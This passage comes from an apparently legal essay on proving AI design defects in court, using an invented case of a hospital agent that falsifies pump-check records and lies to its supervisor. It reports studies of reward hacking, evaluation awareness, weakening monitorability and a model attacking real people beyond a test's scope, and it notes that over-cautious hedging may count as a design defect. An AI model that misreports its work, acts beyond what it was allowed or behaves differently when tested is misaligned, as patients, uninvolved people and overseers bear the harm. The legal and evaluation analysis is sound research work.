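Suppose the patient's expert takes 2,000 work orders from understaffed days and replays each one twice, once in the harness the developer sold and once in a harness that requires a signature or a reading from the pump. All the numbers here are invented. In the sold harness, the agent falsifies 60 of the 2,000 orders, or 3%. In the alternative, it falsifies 6, or 0.3%, each time by attaching an old reading. The 3% rate is far below the 40 false entries out of 60 on the day of the injury because the agent correctly reports missed checks on most understaffed days.

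If hospitals generate 10,000 such orders a year, the alternative design reduces falsifications from 300 to 30. This estimate implies much less harm than the earlier supposition that 500 hospitals would each have one day a year as bad as the patient's, but unlike that supposition, it is based on a test.

Judge Learned Hand gave the usual formula for comparing costs and savings in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

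B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply this reasoning to an AI system's safety architecture, which they would have courts treat as a proxy for the standard of care. For a safeguard that reduces a risk without removing it, P should be the reduction in expected injuries.

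Suppose that an injury costs $2 million and that the alternative costs $400,000 a year, mostly in technicians' time. If one falsification in 500 leads to an injury, avoiding 270 falsifications prevents an average of 0.54 injuries a year. That saves $1.08 million (0.54 × $2 million), well above the cost of the alternative. If injuries were rare enough, the saving would be less than the cost.

| Falsifications that lead to an injury | Injuries avoided per year | Saving per year | Saving minus cost |
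|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.54 | $1,080,000 | $680,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27 | $540,000 | $140,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.135 | $270,000 | −$130,000 |

The alternative breaks even at one injury for every 1,350 falsifications. The experts would therefore argue mostly about the injury rate, which replaying the agent cannot measure. It depends on how often an unchecked pump is faulty and how often staff notice before the pump hurts someone. A court would need hospital records to estimate it. The falsification rates are also uncertain because they come from a sample, but probably much less so.

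The patient could also dispute the other figures. A brain injury that requires lifelong care may cost far more than $2 million. If the injury cost $6 million, the alternative would save $810,000 a year even if only one falsification in 2,000 led to an injury. The patient could also propose a cheaper alternative in which the harness requires a signature only on understaffed days, when the expert found these falsifications. If that reduced the cost to $100,000, the alternative would be worth adopting at every rate in the table.

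Jurors do not have to follow this arithmetic, and some may dislike a company that puts a price on injuries. The calculation may matter more when the developer asks for summary judgment. The developer would then have to persuade the judge that no reasonable jury could find the alternative worth its cost. That is difficult when the answer depends on an injury rate that the experts reasonably dispute.

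### New dangers from a more cautious design

A safer record of pump checks would not be worth adopting if it harmed other patients. The new harness would sometimes leave a checked pump marked as unchecked because a technician had forgotten to sign or the pump had lost its network connection. The expert should count these errors in the same replays. In most hospitals each error would lead to a second check, which is a much smaller harm than an overdose. The developer would have a stronger argument against the new harness if the hospital had so few pumps that a patient might have to wait for one.

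New dangers that are smaller than the ones an alternative removes count against it but do not rule it out.

Over-caution is a more serious problem in systems that give advice. *Defensive AI* (Gringras, 2026) reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson asks about symptoms but give a physician the full clinical picture. Gringras argues that measures meant to protect companies from liability for bad advice may expose them to liability for withholding good advice, possibly under design-defect law. If so, a claimant cannot assume that the more cautious of two models is the safer design. The answers given to physicians would also help a layperson who sued, because they show that the same model could have given the fuller answer.

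Training against deception might have a similar drawback. In the study with Apollo Research, the rules required the models to treat uncertain cases as violations, and to refuse and escalate if they could not comply. An agent that applied these rules strictly might warn the supervisor about every slightly ambiguous pump check, and a supervisor who receives too many warnings may stop reading them. The signature requirement avoids most of this risk because it does not depend on how cautious the model is.

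### Fixes made after the injury

If the developer adds a signature requirement a month after the injury, the patient will want the jury to know. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually prevents this, because it bars claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect in a product or its design. One reason for the rule is that companies might delay improvements if juries could treat them as admissions of fault.

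The judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. A developer that insisted nobody could have built the signature requirement into the harness would risk the jury hearing that it had since done so. The developer would be wiser to concede feasibility and argue only that the requirement's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

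California has a similar rule for negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its highest court refused to apply the rule to strict liability. The maker of an off-road vehicle had switched from aluminium to iron for a gearbox part after a crash. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unchanged, and face many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair from a jury. This reasoning fits AI developers well, because a fault in one model can affect every customer at once. In a Californian trial involving both kinds of claim, the judge could tell jurors to consider the later fix only for strict liability.

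The pump-check patient sued in federal court, where most judges apply Rule 407 even when state law governs liability. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighbouring states, has followed state law instead. A patient with a claim under California law may therefore prefer a California state court, if jurisdiction rules allow a choice.

Rule 407 applies only to measures that a company takes after the injury, so it does not exclude an update released between the sale and the injury. This matters for software because developers update their products often, although the pump agent's developer did not. Many federal courts also allow evidence of changes made after the injury by companies that are not defendants, so the patient might be able to show that a rival had begun to require signatures.

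Many courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI, a judge who made this distinction could have excluded OpenAI's later expansion of its monitoring but admitted the experiment in which its production safeguards reduced break-ins more than 100-fold. The safeguards existed before the incident, so Rule 407 would not have applied to them. Likewise, if the pump agent's developer replayed the day of the injury with a signature requirement and recorded the results, the patient could request them in discovery and might be able to use them at trial.

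## Getting expert testimony past the judge

A jury will hear about the safer harness only if the judge lets the patient's expert describe it. Ordinary witnesses mostly testify about what they saw or did, but an expert may also give opinions. Jurors can find it hard to tell a sound technical opinion from a confident guess, so the judge screens expert opinions before trial. In the invented pump-check example, the patient sued in federal court, so the federal test for experts applies even though state law decides whether the design was defective.

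### The federal test

For much of the twentieth century, many federal courts asked only whether experts in the field generally accepted a witness's method. The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Judges now have to decide for themselves whether the reasoning behind an opinion is valid and whether it fits the case. The Court suggested that they consider:

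- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- how often it gives wrong answers;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

None of these is decisive, so a new method can pass if it is a good one.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude expert testimony when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals found in equipment he had worked on. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses, but he was an adult with a far smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony. An expert who used a study of coding models to explain a hospital agent's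 behaviour would face the same objection.

*Joiner* also requires appeal courts to defer to the trial judge on these questions unless the judge abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite rulings on very similar testimony, and both can survive an appeal.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the screening to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The claimants' expert examined the tyre, mostly by eye, found too few signs of misuse, and concluded that a defect must have caused the blowout. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It expected experts to be as rigorous in court as people in their field are at work. This standard is useful for AI cases because a judge could ask whether an AI engineer would rely on the same test when deciding whether to release a model.

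Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Since an amendment of December 2023, the rule has also stated expressly that the party offering the expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
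- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The drafters added the burden of proof because some judges had been letting juries resolve doubts about an expert's data or how the expert applied a method. The patient does not have to convince the judge that the expert is right. A judge can admit two experts who contradict each other if both worked reliably.

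### State courts

If the patient sued in a state court, a different test might apply. Courts in New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington still use the general acceptance test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector. This test can hurt a claimant whose expert uses a sound but very new technique. It can also help, because these courts often examine only the expert's method and are less strict about the conclusion drawn from it.

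Applying *Frye* to AI is awkward. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) points out that a court must first identify the relevant field and then decide what acceptance means in it. People may accept the idea of a driverless car without accepting that a particular car is ready for the road. Similarly, researchers may agree that replaying a model is a good way to study it but disagree about what a particular set of replays proves.

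California's main precedent is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants claimed that the university had mishandled a clinical trial and cost it large future profits. Its expert calculated those profits by comparing the company with the largest in the industry. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the state's highest court upheld that decision. Under *Sargon*, a judge excludes opinions that are speculative, rest on unsuitable material, or are not supported by the material they rest on. The judge may not choose between competing experts. California also keeps a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques, so some AI evidence may have to pass both tests.

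### The social media rulings

The litigation over social media addiction is the nearest recent guide to how judges may treat experts on software design. Before the Los Angeles trial that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube, the companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude eleven of the plaintiffs' experts. She admitted ten, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025). She excluded the eleventh, a Danish psychologist who had treated adolescents but had not done research and gave no methodology for her opinions.

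The companies' main objection was that the experts had not separated the effects of design features from those of the posts people saw. Kuhl (2025), in *Social Media Cases*, answered that these witnesses only had to show that the design could cause such harm in general, not that nothing else could or that it had harmed a particular plaintiff. An AI expert could similarly testify that a scoring rule can train a model to falsify records without claiming that it explains every false entry. Somebody would still have to connect the rule to the 40 unchecked pumps.

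Her ruling also deals with the lack of published studies that the first people injured by any new technology will face. She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which three experts linked diesel exhaust to a type of lymphoma although no study had stated that conclusion. The trial judge excluded their testimony, but the appeal court reversed, partly because some questions are too new or too narrow for the literature to have covered. But in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another California court upheld the exclusion of an expert who based his opinion about a diabetes drug on one study, conceded that its result could have been due to chance, and left out human studies that found no link.

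Arturo Bejar is probably the most useful of the ten witnesses to compare with an AI expert. He had worked on safety at Meta, and after leaving he tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as advertised. The companies objected that his tests could not measure what caused mental illness. Kuhl agreed that he was not qualified to give opinions about illness, but she let him testify about the safety features and about how the design encourages excessive use. No academic literature supported his way of testing, but it was ordinary practice in the industry. An engineer who has spent years probing AI models for bad behaviour could also argue that their methods are ordinary practice in their industry.

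Kuhl was stricter about states of mind. She barred one expert from telling the jury what the companies "knew or should have known", and another from giving opinions about their intent. Both could still discuss internal documents relevant to their own subjects.

Federal judges may be less generous than Kuhl, although the federal social media litigation has also gone well for the plaintiffs so far. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) complains that the court there admitted much of the plaintiffs' causation testimony when the experts had not reliably tied it to specific features. The firm was writing for defence lawyers, but its reading of the rule is reasonable. Since 2023, a federal judge who thinks an expert has applied a method badly is not supposed to leave that problem to the jury. The pump-check patient should prepare for a judge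 who applies the rule strictly.

Developers' experts have to meet the same standard. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media is not harmful for children. If the pump agent's developer wants an expert to tell the jury that the agent was merely confused, that expert will need data too. The developer also has to disclose its expert's evidence in time. Before a later trial, Kuhl barred parts of a report by Snap's expert because the company had disclosed them too late for the plaintiff to respond, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*.

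### What happens when a judge excludes the expert

A claimant whose expert is excluded often loses the case. In states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design, the patient would have little other evidence that a differently trained model was feasible and safer, and the developer would ask for summary judgment. A claimant can also lose on appeal after winning at trial. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a defective heater and won a jury verdict. An appeal court decided that the judge should not have admitted their experts' testimony, then entered judgment for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court could do this without giving the family a second chance to find better evidence.

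Excluding experts has a larger effect when many plaintiffs rely on the same ones. Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026) describes a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in California excluded the experts who linked heavy metals in baby food to autism and attention disorders. Over 100 cases were pending in that proceeding. In litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, the court excluded the experts on causation and later granted summary judgment to Pfizer.

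Excluding one expert can also lead to the exclusion of another. In a separate baby-food case, a California judge excluded one expert and then a second, because the second had based his conclusions on the first one's findings, according to Mealey's *Experts Connecting Metal In Baby Food To ASD/ADHD Out In California Case* (2025). The pump-check patient's case has the same weakness, because the comparison of costs and savings uses the falsification rates from the replays. If the judge excludes the replay expert, an economist who presents that comparison will probably be excluded too.

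Some of the evidence would not have to come from expert witnesses. A hospital supervisor could explain how technicians signed for checks before the hospital began using the agent, and lawyers could ask the developer's engineers why they left that step out. In a state with a consumer-expectations test, that testimony might be enough for the claim about the harness. The claim about the scoring rule would be very hard to prove without an expert.

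Developers may ask the judge to rule early on whether the experts can testify. In the litigation over Tylenol and autism, the judge and the parties agreed to start with discovery on whether the drug could cause the condition at all. Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a pro-business legal group, notes that the second phase of discovery was never necessary. Splitting discovery this way saves money if the claim is bad, but it is risky for someone suing over an AI system, because the judge may have postponed discovery of the records their expert needs.

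### Getting access to the model and its records

In an AI case, meeting the requirement of "sufficient facts or data" depends largely on access to evidence. The patient's expert needs the following material, and the developer holds most of it.

| Material | Why the expert needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | A later version with the same product name may behave differently |
| Its settings, including the system prompt, the harness, the tools and the degree of randomness in its output | A change in any of these can change what the agent does |
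| The logs | They show what information the agent had when it made each entry and answered the supervisor |
| Training records, including the tasks, the scoring program and any copies of the model saved along the way | They show whether training rewarded false entries, and whether these became more common |
| Internal test results | They show what the developer had found before the sale, and which tests an outsider could repeat |

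Testing the developer's current product over the internet would be a poor substitute. The model may have changed, and the developer could watch every test the expert ran.

Baker and Hobart expect frequent disputes over how much information about an AI system a party must hand over. Federal rules normally require each side to identify the material it may use within 14 days of an early planning conference, and Baker and Hobart think this deadline may be unrealistic where AI is involved. They also find it hard to imagine a credible peer review of an AI system without access to its algorithm, weights and data. They give the example of a Stanford program that read chest X-rays. Outside reviewers discovered that it relied partly on signs of which type of machine had taken the image, which its makers had not noticed. These signs helped the program predict illness because portable machines are used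 mainly on hospital patients, who are more likely to be ill.

The paper is mainly about AI output that a party offers as evidence, such as a facial recognition match. Its argument for access seems even stronger when the AI system is the product that allegedly hurt someone.

A developer will reply that its weights and training methods are trade secrets. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of claims that such secrets cannot be disclosed even to a court, because Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already lets a judge order that a secret "be revealed only in a specified way". The concern is still real, since a model can be very expensive to train and cheap to copy. A sensible order might have the expert work on an offline computer that the developer controls, and forbid the expert from taking the weights away. It should also bar the developer from monitoring the expert's tests.

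Such an order may make it harder to find an expert, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the developer's competitors, and a judge is unlikely to give them access. That leaves academics, independent testing groups and former employees. Discovery must also be proportionate to the case. The patient has a strong argument for seeing the simulated maintenance shifts and the program that scored them, but a weak one for seeing all the text used in pretraining.

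### Lost models and missing logs

If the developer has retired the model and deleted its weights, an expert cannot replay what it did. A party has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so the patient's lawyer should write to the developer and the hospital very soon after the injury. The letter should list the weights, the harness, the software needed to run them, the logs, the training records and the pump. Storing a retired model is cheap compared with training one. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes it harder for other developers to call preservation impractical.

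The expert will also have to show that the preserved model is the one the hospital used. A cryptographic hash, which is a value calculated from the whole contents of a file, can help because even a tiny change to the file produces a different value. Baker and Hobart discuss using hashes to authenticate images, and a developer that recorded the hash of its weights at the time of sale could use the same method.

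Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against that party. A developer that deleted an old model on a routine schedule, before anyone had been hurt, would normally face no penalty.

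The rule also does not address records that were never made. *Acting with AI*, published in June 2026, proposes that the developer or deployer that controls the logging keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If the logs were missing or selective, a court could treat this as evidence of a defective design, shift the burden of proof to that party, or presume that the missing records would have hurt its case. The reasoning is that the company most likely to be sued also decides what to record.

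The proposal to shift the burden is the more convincing part. Without it, a company can make itself harder to sue by recording less. It would change the law, though, because federal judges may not presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them unless that party meant to deprive the other side of them. Treating poor logs as a design defect is harder to justify because the claimant also has to show that the defect caused the injury. A missing log usually makes an accident harder to explain but does not cause it. There are exceptions, such as when a supervisor would have read the log and caught the false entries in time.

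The pump agent's harness kept logs, so the patient would need this argument only if the developer or the hospital had failed to preserve them.

### The Reference Manual and proposed Rule 707

Federal judges who want help with technical evidence can turn to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish. It is not binding. The fourth edition, from 2025, has new guides to computer science and artificial intelligence. Baker and Hobart, who wrote the AI guide, knew of no court that had yet applied the *Daubert* factors to AI.

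They advise judges to apply the factors to a particular system in a particular use, not to AI in general. The judge should first establish what is being tested, which might be the training data, the algorithm or the whole system. An error rate measured on one population may be wrong for another. They also doubt that a single leading case will settle when AI evidence is admissible, the way one did for DNA. A ruling in favour of replays in some other case would therefore help the pump-check patient only a little.

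The guide is less useful where it warns that many AI systems keep learning in use, so that the same tool may be more reliable at one time than another. The pump agent's weights have not changed since the sale, and a footnote in the guide acknowledges that some models stop learning once they are in use. An expert who has the right version can run the same model that the hospital ran, whereas the tyre expert in *Kumho Tire* could not test the tyre as it was before it blew out.

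A separate proposal, Rule 707, would cover machine output that a party offers without an expert witness. According to the text in Law360, the output would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. Output from basic scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, and the public could comment until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

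Rule 707 was not in force in early December 2026. In May the committee decided not to advance it and to gather more views, including at a small conference planned for the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Published reports show no later decision. The American Bar Association opposes the rule, arguing that existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

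The delay should matter little to the patient, because the agent's false entries are facts in the case, not an opinion offered to the jury. Rule 707 might apply if the patient's lawyers had another AI model read thousands of pages of the agent's written reasoning and label the deceptive passages, then gave the labels to the jury without a witness. That would be unwise anyway, since an expert who had checked a sample of the labels by hand could present them under Rule 702 and answer questions about the mistakes.

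### Three opinions in the pump-check example

The following opinions are invented, like the rest of the example. A judge would probably admit this one:

> I ran the hospital's version of the model on 2,000 work orders from understaffed days. It falsified 60 in the harness that the developer sold, and 6 in a harness that required a technician's signature or a reading from the pump. The developer could have built the second harness at the time of the sale, which would have prevented most falsifications of this kind.

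The expert used the right model, changed one thing and counted the results. The developer's expert can repeat the test. The opinion also stays within the data, because it covers only false entries and leaves the injury to other witnesses. The developer will point out that the rate was far higher on the day of the injury. Ideally the expert would replay that day as well, but a jury can weigh this kind of criticism.

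The next opinion is doubtful:

> The developer's scoring rule taught the model to falsify pump checks.

Suppose the expert has read the scoring program and has training records showing that false entries earned full points and became more common. The expert also cites the study by Højmark and colleagues on models that learn to side with their grader. This evidence is relevant, but the expert has not trained a second model under a different rule and cannot rule out that the agent was merely confused. The developer would point out that OpenAI, with all its records, drew only a tentative link between training and the Hugging Face incident. A judge could find the gap between the evidence and the expert's conclusion too great under *Joiner*, or could decide that the conclusion was a reasonable inference from the available evidence. An appeal court would probably uphold either ruling.

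The expert could improve the opinion by giving the same work orders to copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier copy rarely falsified checks and the later one often did, the inference would be much stronger, although other parts of the training could also explain the change. The opinion would also be easier to support if it said that the scoring rule "made falsification more likely" rather than "taught" it.

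A judge would very likely exclude the last opinion:

> The agent wanted to deceive the supervisor, and the developer knew that it would.

The expert has no reliable method for establishing what software wants, or whether it wants anything. The word "want" might also lead jurors to judge the agent as they would a dishonest employee, when the question is whether the product was defective. The statement about the developer's knowledge has the problem Kuhl identified in the social media cases, because an expert on AI has no special skill in working out what a company knew. The patient's lawyers can instead show the jury the developer's test results and messages and let it decide what the developer knew.

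The expert can provide most of what the patient needs from this opinion by describing the agent's behaviour. The expert could testify that the agent told the supervisor all 60 pumps had passed, that its log contained no record of checks on 40 of them, and, if the replays confirm this, that it gave false answers more often when an honest answer would have reopened work orders.

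## Using test results to show how the model behaves

In the invented pump-check example, the opinion a judge would most readily admit depends on one experiment, in which the patient's expert replayed 2,000 work orders. Under Rule 702, the developer's lawyers can attack that experiment on the *Daubert* factors, such as its error rate, and on how well it fits the facts of the case.

### What different tests can prove

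Developers and outside groups run general evaluations, usually before release, to look for broad types of misbehaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, so it would be hard to accuse them of designing the test to help one side of a lawsuit. But their result would be of little use to a court considering the pump agent, because a model that never sabotages research could still falsify maintenance records. Also, one of the four models was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which may behave differently from the version customers received.

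General evaluations are most useful for proving what a developer knew. A court will usually let a claimant use a company's own test reports against it. An outside institute's report is hearsay, meaning a statement someone made outside the courtroom. Unless an exception applies, the jury may hear about the report only through an expert who relied on it, or may not hear about it at all.

An expert can instead build a test for the lawsuit, for example by inventing 50 understaffed days at hospitals of different sizes. Such a test fits the case much better, but the expert works for one side and could keep changing the scenarios until the agent misbehaved. Judges are aware of this risk. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the court treated research done independently of any lawsuit as an important sign of reliability.

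A replay runs the same model again on the recorded situation, with or without one change. It usually matches the facts of the case most closely, because the agent receives the same instructions, orders and staff messages. A model's output is partly random, so the expert has to replay a day many times. If the agent made false entries in 70 of 100 replays of the day of the injury, the jury would know that it normally handled such a day this way. If it did so in only 2, the developer could argue that the day was unusual, but a design that lets a rare event hurt a patient can still be defective.

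Replays get less faithful as they go on. If the replayed agent does something new, such as telling the supervisor about the missed checks, the log won't contain the supervisor's reply, so the expert has to make one up. The first false entry is therefore the safest thing to measure.

The expert's 2,000 work orders come from other understaffed days. They show how the agent usually behaves in those conditions, but not why it behaved as it did on the day of the injury.

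### How precise the pump-check figures are

Another 2,000 orders would have given slightly different counts, so the expert should report a 95% confidence interval with each rate. If researchers calculated such intervals for many experiments, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Harness | False entries | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 60 of 2,000 | 3.0% | about 2.3% to 3.8% |
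| Signature or pump reading required | 6 of 2,000 | 0.3% | about 0.14% to 0.65% |

A common shortcut is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the rate p, where n is the number of runs and

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the harness as sold, the standard error is 0.38 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 2.3% to 3.7%. This shortcut is unreliable for rare events, so the table uses a method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For the safer harness, Wilson's method gives 0.14% to 0.65%, compared with 0.06% to 0.54% from the shortcut.

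The intervals are far apart, so the difference between the harnesses is unlikely to be due to chance. But the uncertainty does affect the comparison of costs and savings. The expert estimated that the safer harness avoids 270 falsifications a year, but from sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 195 to about 355. If one falsification in 1,000 leads to an injury that costs $2 million, the yearly saving is between about $390,000 and $710,000. The low end is just under the $400,000 that the safer harness costs.

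The developer may respond with its own test, in which the agent handled 300 orders and falsified none. A true rate near 1% is still just about compatible with that result, because the chance of 300 clean results in a row at a 1% rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 10,000 orders a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 false entries. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n after n runs without a failure. The developer would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence.

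### Why 2,000 orders may count as far fewer

These calculations all assume that work orders are independent of each other, like coin tosses. Orders from the same day are not independent, because an agent that has falsified one check may well falsify the next.

Suppose that the 2,000 orders came from 50 understaffed days, each with 40 pumps that nobody had checked, and that all 60 false entries fell on three of those days, with 20 on each. The expert has then really observed three bad days out of 50. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

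design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of orders per day, and ρ measures how alike results from the same day are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different days) to 1 (identical). In this example ρ is about 0.48 and the design effect is about 20, so the 2,000 orders contain roughly as much information as 100 independent ones. The interval around 3% widens to about 1–8%. The comparison between the two harnesses would also depend heavily on three days, which is a good reason to replay more days before trial.

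Running the same 50 days ten times each would show more precisely how the agent handles those days, but it would show nothing about days that the expert left out. Testing by UK AISI in July 2026 has the same limit. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Those runs are good evidence about that challenge, in which the agents had internet access and some safety filters were switched off, but a court can't use them to work out how often agents attack strangers in general.

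In 2025 UK AISI published HiBayES, statistical software for evaluations whose results are grouped in this way. An expert who treats 2,000 related orders as 2,000 independent observations will therefore find it hard to claim that no better method was known.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay study

UK AISI later replayed the worst of its July runs, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had described the people involved as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model would have stopped with better information.

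An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access answered its commands, so the replays could not hurt anyone. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

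Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of clarifications. When the researchers added a section stating that the people were real and out of scope, and that the model must not attack them, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays. A court could follow this comparison easily because only that section of the summary differs between the two sets of runs. The 12% rate is imprecise, with an interval of about 4% to 30%, but a drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance.

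In the rest of the study, the researchers added the 16 clarifications in random combinations, so those results don't show what each one did by itself. The pump-check expert should change one fact at a time. The expert could bring back the two absent technicians in one set of replays, require a signature in another, and reword the supervisor's question in a third.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model directly. When the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in the replays. Five of the six other models in the comparison showed the same gap between answers and behaviour. The wording of the question mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. A developer would therefore prove very little by showing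 a jury its agent promising never to falsify a pump check.

A lawyer could argue that the study does not fit the facts of the case. The researchers replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones in every condition, so even their baseline is not an exact replay. Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that their findings come from hacking challenges and may not apply to other work. The pump-check expert can avoid some of these problems by leaving the record unedited and using a copy of the hospital's maintenance database to answer the agent's commands.

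To find out whether the July behaviour was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated challenges and ran each of them several times on eight models. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of a forbidden attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. The low rates need careful reading:

- Claude Opus 5.5 never reached the final stage in 300 runs, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be near 1%, or higher, because the 300 runs used only 100 scenarios.
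- GPT-5.5 never reached it either, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier setting.
- Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in 8% of runs, but it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so the test may have stopped before it could misbehave.

When a test finds no misbehaviour, a judge should ask whether the model refrained from it or had no opportunity. A test harness that rejects every false entry would make the pump agent look honest even if the agent would record false entries when allowed to.

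### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, has become more common in recent models and makes AI systems harder to investigate. Yet understanding what happened after an incident is more important than ever, according to UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

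Awareness of being tested usually makes a model look safer than it is. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025) reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In UK AISI's 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

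A model can also conclude that its surroundings are simulated. It may then do things it would avoid if it treated the people and systems as real, which would make the test overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay comparisons.

Developers have begun to measure how often models are aware of being tested, but that frequency doesn't show how much awareness changes the results. cheema (2026) makes this criticism about Mythos 5.2 in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test affected a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A judge who asked for the audits' error rate would need that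 estimate too.

In court, the bias mostly helps claimants. If an agent falsifies records even when it suspects a test, it probably does so at least as often in real use, and a clean pre-sale report is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer could answer that the pump agent treated the replays as a simulation in which no patient could come to harm. The patient could settle this by comparing the replays with the hospital's own logs. If the agent also falsified about 3% of such orders on real understaffed days, neither kind of awareness can be distorting the replays much.

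Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations will stop being informative unless their designers allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. They suggest using game theory to check a test's design. That seems sensible for new evaluations, but an expert replaying recorded work has a simpler defence against strategic behaviour, because the material is ordinary work and should look like it.

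### Contrived scenarios and missing controls

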